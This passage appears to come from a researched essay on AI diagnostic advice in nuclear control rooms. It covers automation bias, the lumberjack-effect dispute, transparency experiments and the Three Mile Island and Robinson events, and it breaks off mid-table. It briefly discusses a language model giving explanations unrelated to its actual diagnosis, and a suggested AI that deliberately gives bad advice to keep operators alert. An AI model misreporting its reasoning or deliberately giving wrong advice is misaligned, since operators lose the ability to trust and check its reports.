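Bye suggests that even language models might be useful here, as an addition to the operators' own analysis. He notes that operators often recognise the plant's state from the overall pattern of alarms. Filtering out alarms removes part of that pattern, which is a good reason to keep the original panel in view.

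The Palo Verde operators asked for a delay between fault messages so that the new system wouldn't flood them as well. Ulrich and colleagues thought the delay was unnecessary, because software that identifies the root cause can filter out the other messages. But if the software identifies the wrong cause, it may hide the alarms that contradict its diagnosis.

### Still outside commercial control rooms

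There is no public sign that any commercial nuclear control room uses PRO-AID, an AI alarm filter or Idaho's support system. Ulrich and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no operating plant had yet adopted their concept. Menser quotes Vilim as saying that the "next logical step" was to load PRO-AID onto a plant's computer for a trial, and that the main hurdle would be persuading regulators that it wouldn't distract operators. Argonne's current list of applications still includes only simulator studies and analysis of plant data.

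Conventional aids have advanced further. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission study examined a new alarm system, computerised procedures and a graphic plant display in an older control room. It found that they generally supported crews and reduced their workload, but it did not examine AI diagnosis.

Utilities seem more interested in using PRO-AID for maintenance. Vilim's slides paraphrase one utility as wanting to go beyond its existing anomaly detection software and another as wanting the option of not replacing an employee who might retire in five years. An advanced reactor developer wanted to postpone routine maintenance. None of these requests requires a screen in the control room.

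Vilim once recommended roughly this order. In Reuters Events' *AI finds a place in nuclear O&M*, he argued for starting with uses that had a clear economic benefit and said "let's leave operational safety for last". Kathryn Huff, then a senior official at the US Department of Energy, expected that AI in non-safety systems could soon reduce operators' mental effort, but not control the reactor. The article is undated, but it calls Huff acting assistant secretary, a title she held from May 2021 to May 2022. Both remarks therefore predate the GPT-4 work and don't show what either of them thinks now.

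### Reasons to put advice in the control room

The main argument for diagnostic advice is that it could help operators identify faults faster. Idaho National Laboratory found that how well operators handle some plant upsets is limited by how quickly they can diagnose the fault and act. If they take too long, the protection system trips the reactor. Because this automatic trip already covers the urgent cases, faster diagnosis would mostly prevent lost production. It could also improve safety slightly, because avoiding a trip avoids a demand on the equipment that cools the reactor afterwards.

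A better safety argument for diagnostic software is that it can help with rare faults, which an operator may see once in a career or never. Equations based on conservation of mass apply whether or not anyone has seen the fault, and software can check all of them every few seconds. A crew could do the same reasoning by hand, but probably not while answering alarms and working through a procedure.

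### Reasons to keep it out

The most serious objection is that a confident but wrong diagnosis could be worse than none. A crew that believes a flow meter has failed may stop looking for a leak. Ulrich and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by letting operators dismiss a warning and by showing the suspect component among its neighbours. Simulator experiments could test whether operators use these features to check the diagnosis.

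GPT-4's fluent language could make matters worse. Bye distinguishes explaining how an AI works internally from explaining the reasons for its conclusion, and thinks only the second may be achievable. For PRO-AID, a good explanation would list the failed equations and the readings behind them. GPT-4 can make that list easier to read, but it can also add a plausible reason that played no part in the diagnosis.

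There is also no agreed way to validate such advice. Håkansson and Blackett found a lack of guidance even on which algorithm to use for which application. PRO-AID's equations are easier to test than a neural network. Still, Ulrich and colleagues wrote that the software would need extensive testing on more systems, and that each plant's sensors and layout pose a different challenge. Tests of the equations wouldn't cover the language model. A plant could reasonably install PRO-AID with fixed messages instead of the language model.

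Formally, the licensed operator decides and the plant's owner answers for the result, but accountability is less clear in practice. Suppose the system identifies a bad sensor, the operator disagrees and shuts down the reactor, and the sensor later proves faulty. The log will record that the operator rejected correct advice at considerable cost. After a few such cases, operators may need some courage to disagree, even if the rules haven't changed. Owners would need to decide beforehand that an operator may reject the advice without having to prove it wrong.

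### Does advice need a one-in-a-million failure rate?

Bye compared AI that is right 94% of the time with a required failure rate of around one in a million, but he didn't specify whether the required rate was per hour, per year or per use. A rough comparison can treat both figures as applying to each diagnosis.

At 94% accuracy, the tool is wrong 6 times in 100. If the crew fails to catch one in ten of those errors, 6 diagnoses in 1,000 are wrong and accepted. To keep harmful outcomes below one in a million, the remaining barriers, such as independent alarms and the automatic trip, would have to fail in no more than about one in 6,000 of those cases. Good protection equipment might achieve that for the faults it covers. The advice therefore doesn't have to meet the one-in-a-million limit by itself, as long as the tool, crew and other barriers meet it together. This fits Bye's view that a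 safety claim can rest on conventional systems running in parallel.

The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, and bad advice can break that assumption. If a crew bypasses a working sensor because the software has flagged it as faulty, the same error may also disable an alarm. Advice that can lead operators to switch off or ignore a protection needs to be far more reliable than 94%, or the plant needs a rule requiring operators to confirm the advice by other means first.

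As with the accuracy claimed for sorting condition reports, an average can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. A tool that is right 98% of the time on familiar faults and 20% of the time on rare ones would average 94% if rare faults made up a twentieth of all cases. Publishing accuracy by type of fault would be more useful, along with how often the tool correctly reports that it cannot make a diagnosis.

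Research on chemical plants gives some idea of what imperfect AI can do when other safeguards are in place. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose that a separate program or simulation check every action a language model suggests before the plant carries it out. *OperAItor* (2026) tests AI agents on a simulated chemical plant with 11 independent safety functions. Checked agents reduced the number of fault scenarios that ended in a plant stop from 18 to between 5 and 8, and recovered between 52% and 66% of the money lost. They were clearly useful, though far from one-in-a-million reliability. But the benchmark mostly measures avoided stops and costs, on a simulated plant where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

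A similar check could make nuclear advice safer, although it would test the proposed action rather than the diagnosis. Testing the action is sometimes enough. In the letdown scenario, PRO-AID couldn't distinguish a break from a blockage, but the system recommended the procedure for isolating the line, a sensible response to either. When the possible causes call for different actions, the screen should show all of them, along with a reading or test that would separate them. Bye asks whether a language model should explore possible causes or present a final diagnosis, and the evidence so far supports only exploring causes.

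## Simulator experiments on operators working with automation

A tool that sometimes gives wrong advice is safe only if somebody notices the errors. Researchers began studying how well people do this long before AI was offered to nuclear plants, mostly using simpler automation such as autopilots and computerised procedures. They still disagree about the results, and the nuclear experiment central to the disagreement used only eight crews.

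### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation.

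Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An operator who has watched automation for years may have lost this skill, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy control.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and a classroom can't replace that. Bainbridge suspected that the automation of her time depended on supervisors who had once run the same plants by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills. Bye has the same concern about AI and asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to step in.

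An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must make the first decisions with very little information.

Monitoring automation is also difficult. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people lost attention after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happened. Plants therefore rely on alarms to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails. Owners install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, but then expect an operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

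These problems coincide when an operator has to take over from the automation. This usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most operator training.

She bases her argument on other people's studies, many of them from aviation and ordinary process plants, so her paper can't establish how large these effects are in a nuclear control room. She also makes an exception for faults that develop within seconds, writing that a pressurised water reactor needs a reliable automatic response to them. The automatic trip is meant to provide that response. Her argument matters more for slower faults, where the crew has time to make a difference.

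Operators using an advisory system still work the controls themselves, so the system should harm their manual skills less than their diagnostic skills. Bainbridge expected people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking the problem through. If PRO-AID identifies every leak, the crew gradually stops practising how to find one.

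### Bias, lost awareness and misplaced trust

Later researchers named several of these problems. One is automation bias, which means relying on a machine without enough independent checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake that experimenters can count. An operator may accept a wrong diagnosis without looking at a second instrument, or may not look at a pump's vibration trend because the detector has flagged nothing.

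The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise automation instead of doing the task. For example, a crew might be isolating a leak using a computerised procedure that tracks which steps they have finished. If the screen goes blank, the operator may not know which valves are already shut. The operator had good reason to trust the system, which had been right until then, but can't continue without it.

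Miscalibrated trust is a mismatch between how much someone trusts a system and how good the system is. Bye points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. After a month of incorrect flags, for instance, a crew might ignore a correct one. He prefers to call the quality of the system "trustworthiness". Engineers can make a tool more trustworthy without changing how much anyone trusts it.

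Automation bias and skill loss also have different remedies. A display that shows the evidence for a diagnosis might reduce automation bias, because the operator can check that evidence, but it won't restore a skill the operator hasn't used for five years.

### The lumberjack dispute

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should help operators while it works and hurt their performance more when it fails. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 earlier experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, later defended the effect in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

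Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of the work at one stage of a task, or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

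| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern, but rankings don't show how large an effect is. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that recoveries took a few seconds longer or that they failed completely. Most participants were students working on laboratory tasks, and only four of the 18 experiments included anyone else.

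The meta-analysis is best known for a more specific finding from six experiments in which the automation crossed from analysing a situation to choosing an action. In these, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and averaging those two gives almost exactly the published figure. Two experiments are not much evidence for the advice that a tool should offer a diagnosis and let the crew decide what to do, although the advice may still be sensible.

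Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for such trade-offs among licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews tested a pressure relief system with manual procedures and with three different degrees of automation, in an order that varied between crews. They had to handle a valve that failed to close. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the valve.

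Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, while the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew manage a broken valve, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the aid fails.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant quantities mattered most. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
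- The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, because they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't compare good days with bad ones.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose help they have come to rely on, and these crews never lost it. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that automated procedures don't stop a crew from handling a plant fault.

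The objection about sample size is also serious. With eight crews, a comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect is large, with an average difference about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance, so the lack of a significant result doesn't establish that automation did no harm.

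*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), gives some of the numbers for what seems to be the same experiment, run in Halden's simulator laboratory in 2002. The improvement in awareness has a p-value of 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the p-value for the out-of-the-loop ratings is well below that. So the result that contradicts the lumberjack effect is statistically weaker than the one that supports it. However, the ratings measure how operators felt, and they may have felt less capable than they were.

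The statistics also imply that the researchers analysed more than eight independent units, probably by counting operators individually. Operators in the same crew see the same events and talk to each other, so counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is.

The researchers answer some of these concerns. They say the awareness test picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment, and that similar methods had detected expected effects before. These are good reasons to think the laboratory's methods can detect some effects, but they don't show that the methods could have detected this one.

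### Other evidence from Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed three other experiments. In one, at the French utility EDF in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or how well participants performed when the automation failed. The published statistics suggest that it had about six participants. One slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone, while the summary table lists them as licensed operators. If the first description is right, this experiment shouldn't count as evidence about licensed crews.

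In 2009, the Halden researchers tested automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, with operators helping when something failed. They searched performance scores, videos and interviews for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the crews had stayed in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance hadn't occurred.

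In the remaining experiment, from 1998, the more basic difficulty was rating how automated each of the six realistic scenarios was. The reanalysis could produce almost any ranking, depending on whether it counted the automatic actions, added up how long they lasted, or subtracted the work people did by hand. Researchers can change the automation in a laboratory and keep the task the same, but in a plant the two usually change together.

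In a separate reply to a defender of the theory, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question why design guidance relies on a model whose predictive value is so doubtful. Their criticism is fair when guidance tells a designer to choose "medium automation", because nobody can say precisely what that means for a control room. The narrower claim that people get worse at a task when they stop doing it doesn't depend on a scale of automation.

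None of these experiments could have tested that claim properly, because skills fade over months or years and a simulator experiment usually lasts hours or days. The crews in 2002 brought skills from ordinary control rooms, as had the former manual operators who worried Bainbridge. Participants in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than they would be on an uneventful night shift. The nuclear experiments are therefore more realistic than the student experiments in most respects, but not in how long people had depended on the automation.

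### When the procedure system is wrong

The meta-analysis measured what happened after automation stopped and people took over by hand. Automation can also fail by continuing to run and giving a wrong answer, which is harder to notice. For a diagnostic tool, undetected wrong answers are probably the bigger risk.

A 2018 simulator study by Taylor and colleagues, described in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024), tested the computerised procedures of the AP1000 reactor. The software checks whether the conditions for each step are met and tracks the crew's place in the procedure. The researchers made these functions fail, and in some runs they shut down the whole system so that the operators had to go back to paper.

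The operators always checked the procedure steps themselves, whatever the software indicated, but they sometimes missed its wrong indications. When the system stopped keeping track of the steps, some also struggled to remember which one they had reached, even though they had been checking the software throughout.

The wrong indications could be especially hard to detect when they matched what the operators expected. This matters for AI diagnosis because a language model's wrong answers are most likely to be plausible ones. Telling operators to verify everything is therefore not enough, because a person can look at the right gauge and see what they expected to see.

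Fernandes and colleagues report signs of over-reliance in working plants too. Four French N4 reactors have a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Reviewers judged it a success overall, but crews had trouble understanding its logic and seemed to accept its recommendations when in doubt. At the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, however, operators took actions that the procedure didn't call for, and lost time because they had to work outside the system.

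A Halden experiment on complex emergencies gives some reason to leave crews able to depart from procedures. When crews knowingly took actions that the current procedure step didn't direct, 67% of these adaptations had positive consequences, though the rest did not clearly help.

### Making the automation visible

One common proposal is to show operators what the automation is doing. Human factors researchers call this transparency, but engineers in other fields use the word for the opposite. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which displays the automation's workings, from "seeing-through" transparency, where the technology works so smoothly that users don't notice it. They cite the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as automation that its developers deliberately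 made invisible to pilots.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the seeing-into kind of transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. In two of them, the displays showed what small automatic devices around the plant were doing, and performance improved as expected. The devices included controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

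In the other experiment, automation controlled plant operations by carrying out procedures, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits didn't appear. The researchers therefore recommend transparency for component-level automation but are cautious about extending it to software that acts as an agent.

A likely reason is that a controller needs less explanation. If a display shows the target level, the actual level and the valve position, the operator can see nearly everything that matters. With software that works through a procedure, the operator also needs to know why it chose this step, what it will do next and what would make it stop. Reading all that leaves less time to monitor the plant. An AI diagnosis is probably closer to the procedure software, especially if a language model explains it in paragraphs.

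The effect of transparency on workload is unclear. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on a transparency model that the US military had developed for decision aids. The effects on workload were weak or limited to some aspects of it. Performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and effects on awareness were small or absent. Slides on a NASA site still present transparency as a way to reduce the harm when automation fails. The evidence supports this claim for simple devices, but it doesn't justify assuming that a good explanation will protect a crew from a bad diagnosis.

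### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers studying AI advice in nuclear plants have produced more tools and interfaces than tests of what people do when the advice is wrong. The programme of the American Nuclear Society's *14th Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025) lists work on a language model to support plant operation, the factors that drive trust in AI, and an interface for predictive maintenance. Ulrich's simulator trials with PRO-AID are among the few in which licensed operators used live diagnoses, and they involved one crew.

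Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, showed conference attendees an interface for monitoring cooling-water pumps and asked for their opinions. The responses suggested that people would be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, provided that the application gave them enough information to trust it. This is encouraging for acceptance, but people might also come to trust a tool that is wrong if the information on the screen is convincing.

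A survey can't measure automation bias, because what people say they would do can differ from what they do. Walker and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which participants would make maintenance decisions with or without a model's recommendation. To measure automation bias this way, researchers would need to include some wrong recommendations and count how often participants followed them.

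*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier studies outside the nuclear industry in which people trusted computers too little in some situations and too much in others. Participants relied more on systems they had seen perform well or that researchers had described as accurate. This is reasonable if the system's accuracy stays the same, but a good record on common faults can lead people to trust it on a rare one.

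Most of that work used advice in fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue. In a conversation, an assistant gives people more evidence of how competent it is, but its confident language can also persuade them. It isn't clear which effect is stronger over many conversations, so the older results may not apply to an assistant that an operator can question.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that trust changes from one decision to the next. It hypothesizes that people with high trust in an assistant are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation on their next decision, and people with low trust are more likely to reject a correct one. Earlier studies found that how trusting someone is in general didn't predict reliance. If the hypothesis holds in control rooms, a test of a crew's first ten diagnoses could misjudge how the crew will rely on the assistant by the hundredth.

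### What an operator adds to a good tool

A simple calculation helps to show why this matters. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right 95% of the time and an operator working alone is right 90% of the time. The result of combining them depends on how often the operator catches the tool's errors and how often the operator wrongly overrules correct advice:

Combined accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − share of correct advice overruled) + 0.05 × (share of errors caught)

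Alice catches 80% of the tool's errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct advice. Ben never overrules correct advice but catches only 20% of the errors. This is what happens over 1,000 diagnoses:

| | Tool errors accepted | Correct advice overruled | Total wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Alice | 10 | 19 | 29 | 97.1% |
| Ben | 40 | 0 | 40 | 96.0% |

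Alice and Ben both do better than the tool or an operator alone. Ben would look better in a plant's daily log because he never rejects good advice, but Alice makes fewer mistakes overall.

Alice's performance is harder to achieve than it looks. An operator who is right 90% of the time and ignored the tool would catch 90% of its errors but also reject 10% of its correct advice, so their accuracy would still be 90%. To be more accurate than a tool that is right 95% of the time, an operator must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. An operator who catches 80% of the tool's errors can therefore overrule at most about 4% of its correct advice.

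If the tool's accuracy rises to 99%, an operator who is to improve on its results has to be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one, and can reject only about 0.8% of its correct advice. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony that as a tool gets better, the person checking it has a harder time improving on it, even though the remaining errors may be the most dangerous.

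The model's biggest omission is that it weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, Alice's mistakes do 119 units of harm (10 × 10 + 19) and Ben's do 400. If rejecting correct advice is ten times as harmful, perhaps because the tool was warning of a real leak, Alice's mistakes do 200 units and Ben's do 40. Ben's mistakes do less total harm than Alice's once a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrongful acceptance. A plant therefore can't use accuracy alone to decide how sceptical its operators should be.

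The model also assumes that an operator who catches an error then finds the right answer. If Alice did so only 90% of the time, her accuracy would fall to 96.7%. The model uses the same catch rate for every fault, but the faults that the tool misdiagnoses may also be harder for people to diagnose. If Alice's catch rate dropped below 38%, she would do worse than the tool alone. The model also leaves out time, and a correct diagnosis is much less useful after the reactor has tripped.

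The rates also change over time. Training may raise the catch rate, while years of good advice may lower it. The 90% rate for an operator working alone may also fall if the operator now rarely works alone.

Comparing overall accuracy would be a very inefficient way to measure this, because an experiment would need over 4,000 diagnoses from each operator to distinguish reliably between Alice's 97.1% and Ben's 96%. Measuring the catch rate directly is much easier. Giving each operator a dozen or so wrong recommendations would usually reveal the difference between catching 80% of them and catching 20%, so even a small number of crews could produce useful results.

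A tool with a 5% error rate makes a dozen errors in about 240 diagnoses, so experimenters who don't have time for that many diagnoses have to make the tool wrong more often. Operators who notice will become more suspicious than they would be in a real plant. Bye has suggested, as a "wild idea", that a language model could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Bainbridge rejected a similar suggestion in 1983 because people who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it. She also mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

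## Three Mile Island and Robinson: training and crew coordination

The crews on shift at Three Mile Island in March 1979 and at H. B. Robinson in March 2010 had no reason to expect trouble, unlike participants in simulator experiments. Both crews missed faults that better analysis might have revealed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated the first event, and NRC inspectors investigated the second. Neither event involved AI, but the findings are detailed enough to help judge whether a better tool or a better-prepared crew would have helped more.

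### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania, lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's coolant. According to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, closed valves also blocked both trains of auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply.

Coolant pressure rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Its lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had commanded the valve to close, not whether it had moved. According to the NRC's account, the staff believed the valve was closed and did not know that cooling water was pouring out. Alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the operators didn't realise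 they had a loss-of-coolant accident.

No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the staff judged it from the level in the pressuriser. This works when the rest of the system is full, but not when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up towards the leak. The pressuriser can then look full while the core is running short of water.

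The high-pressure injection system started automatically and pumped in 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level in the pressuriser was rising and they feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. Without the pressuriser's steam cushion, a small change in the volume of water causes a large change in pressure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators were trying to keep the pressuriser at its specified level, as they had learned to do. It concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

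The volumes of water lost and injected support that conclusion. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, on the website of the local watchdog group TMIA, gives the loss as about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the system's capacity and an average of 320 gallons a minute. Full injection would have replaced three times that amount, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of it. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

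Some investigators called operator error the fundamental cause. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but didn't think this explained why they had reduced it. The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators had been trained to reduce emergency cooling when they saw such symptoms, and that this was "compounded by tunnel vision and bad procedure guidance".

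The blog's explanation seems broadly right, and it suggests that a correct diagnosis alone would not have been enough. The crew remembered their training, so an advisory tool would have had to persuade them that the training didn't apply. Asking an expert might not have helped either, since the Commission found that the plant's managers and engineers also had difficulty analysing events.

### The reforms after 1979

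The post of shift technical advisor was one response to the accident. Regulators and plant owners also changed the emergency procedures. Under the older, event-based procedures, operators first had to identify the accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and then open the procedure for it. If they misidentified it, they followed the wrong instructions. Under the newer, symptom-based procedures, operators check quantities such as pressure, temperature and water level, and respond to those whatever the cause.

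Subcooling is how far the coolant is below its boiling point at the current pressure. At Three Mile Island, operators could have used it to tell that water was boiling in the system even though the pressuriser looked full. Operators now learn to use it routinely. A question in a 2022 NRC examination for senior operators at Robinson describes an accident in which subcooling has fallen to zero and asks what the crew must do with the reactor coolant pumps, and why.

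Plants also added a safety parameter display, which shows in one place the few quantities that matter most for cooling the core and containing radioactivity. It does little analysis, but it saves operators from searching a room full of gauges.

The last major reform was more and better training, especially on simulators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations formed an academy in 1985 that accredits plants' training programmes, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. NEI treats the steady improvement in plant performance since the accident as proof of the institute's impact. Training probably contributed, but equipment and procedures changed over the same period, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much.

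### Robinson, 28 March 2010

These reforms were long established when a cable caught fire at H. B. Robinson Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor in South Carolina, exactly 31 years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor was at full power. A breaker should have cut off the faulty cable within a second but failed to open, and the fault spread through the plant's electrical system. NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), the inspection team's report, gives this sequence:

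| Time | Plant | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | The cable fails and the reactor trips. Several parts of the plant lose power. Steam keeps flowing from the steam generators, and a valve closes, shutting off one source of cooling for the reactor coolant pump seals. | The crew starts the emergency procedures. |
| 18:56 | The fire is burning in electrical equipment. | One of the operators starts the fire procedure, which occupies him for about 30 minutes. |
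| 18:58 | The pressuriser level falls off the bottom of the scale. | The crew doesn't recognise how fast the reactor is cooling. |
| 19:00 | Safety injection starts automatically. The charging pumps fail to switch from a small tank to a much larger one. | The crew restarts the emergency procedures. |
| 19:24 | An alarm reports a hot bearing on a reactor coolant pump. | |
| 19:25 | An unexpected loss of power closes the main steam valves, which ends the rapid cooldown. | |
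| 19:31 | | The crew finds the closed cooling valve and reopens it. |
| 19:37 | The small tank runs dry and the charging pumps stop delivering water. | |
| 19:46 | | The crew discovers that the pumps haven't switched tanks. |
| 22:34 | The damaged equipment gets power again and a second fire starts. | Operators had tried to reset protective relays on the generator. |

Steam flow normally drops after a trip. At Robinson, the loss of power left drain valves open, so steam kept flowing to the condenser and drew heat from the reactor coolant. Water shrinks as it cools, so the pressuriser level and pressure dropped until safety injection started. The coolant's temperature fell by more than the permitted 100°F (56°C) in an hour, and the crew didn't notice during the event or afterwards.

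The pump seals were the more serious problem. They keep reactor coolant from leaking out along the pump shafts, and they need cooling, either from water that the charging pumps inject or from a separate cooling-water circuit that removes heat at a part called the thermal barrier. The crew reopened the valve in that circuit only six minutes before injection stopped, so the seals always had at least one source of cooling. In their risk estimate, NRC analysts assumed that the seals would be damaged after about 20 minutes without cooling.

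Inspectors found no measurable radioactive release, and the plant never approached a safety limit. The analysts estimated a 4.2 in 100,000 chance that an event like this would lead to core damage. The agency considered that high enough to send a larger inspection team.

### How the crew lost track

Robinson had a shift technical advisor on duty, but the advisor and the shift manager both became absorbed in deciding how to classify the emergency. Another operator was handling the fire procedure, as the plant expected him to. That left the control room supervisor and one reactor operator to work through the emergency procedures and watch all the panels. Both told the inspectors they had missed having a third person to check the panels independently.

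The shift manager also called crew updates so often that they interrupted the emergency procedures. The supervisor didn't know that another operator was free to work outside the control room, so a battery charger that the crew should have restarted within 30 minutes stayed off for 39. The technical advisor did later notice that an operator had set the valves incorrectly while trying to switch the charging pumps to the larger tank by hand.

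The procedures had a different weakness. Robinson's main emergency procedure was a flow diagram that often relied on operators' knowledge, while other plants of the same make generally had more explicit instructions. But Robinson's crew did only what was explicitly written in the procedures. They could have stopped the cooldown by closing the main steam valves, but no step called for it, and they didn't consider it. The plant seems to have replaced the main emergency procedure since, because the 2022 examination refers to one with a different name.

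Training made the crew less suspicious of what they saw. A reactor coolant pump had lost power, and two crew members told inspectors that they knew safety injection was coming because the cooldown looked like one they had seen in the simulator. The simulator scenario started at 50% power, where losing a pump and tripping the reactor leads to safety injection. The plant had been running at full power, where injection is less likely. The crew relied on a familiar pattern, as experienced operators should, but it did not fit this event.

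The simulator was also wrong about the cooling valve. In the plant, the valve closed when its power supply dipped for about ten seconds, but in the simulator it stayed open. The operators had no reason to check it, and it stayed closed for 39 minutes.

Some of these weaknesses had already appeared in simulator training. Inspectors read six sets of evaluations from the crews' sessions between 2008 and 2010, and four criticised how crews had monitored or controlled important plant quantities. One crew hadn't noticed that valves were releasing steam and had made no attempt to control the coolant temperature. But trainers had not run a scenario as complex as the real event, or one that took an operator away from the panels for so long. After the event, each crew went through a week of remedial training, which the inspectors judged effective.

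In January 2011, the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* recorded two violations, one for not following procedures properly and one for inadequate training. Both were tied to "White" findings, the agency's term for low to moderate safety significance. The NRC closed those two findings and a third White one after an inspection that ended in June.

### What a tool could have changed

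The rest of this comparison is a thought experiment. Knowing the fault makes it easier to imagine a tool that would have detected it, and no one can count the false alarms that tool would have raised in the years before.

To help at Three Mile Island, the tool would have had to detect the leak through the relief valve well before much of the core was uncovered, and preferably before the operators cut injection. It would have repeated the crew's mistake if it had relied on the lamp, but a check of the physics, like PRO-AID's, might have shown that the pressure and temperature readings implied boiling, which didn't fit a system full of water. Even if the diagnosis had taken ten minutes, it would have come more than two hours before anyone stopped the leak.

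The operators and their supervisor would have received the message, but whether they used it might have depended on the action it recommended. Advice to restore full injection contradicted their training, and if it was wrong, the plant might go solid. But closing a backup valve could stop the leak, and this was a simple way to test the diagnosis. A sceptical crew might have tried that, seen the pressure stop falling, and then believed the rest of the diagnosis. A subcooling display could have given them much of the same help without any AI, if somebody had taught them what a reading of zero meant.

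At Robinson, a tool would have had several chances to help:

| What it had to detect | When | Who would have received the message | Could they have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breaker with no power to open itself | From November 2008, when its lamp stayed dark | An engineer with about 17 months to check | Yes, if they had looked beyond the lamp |
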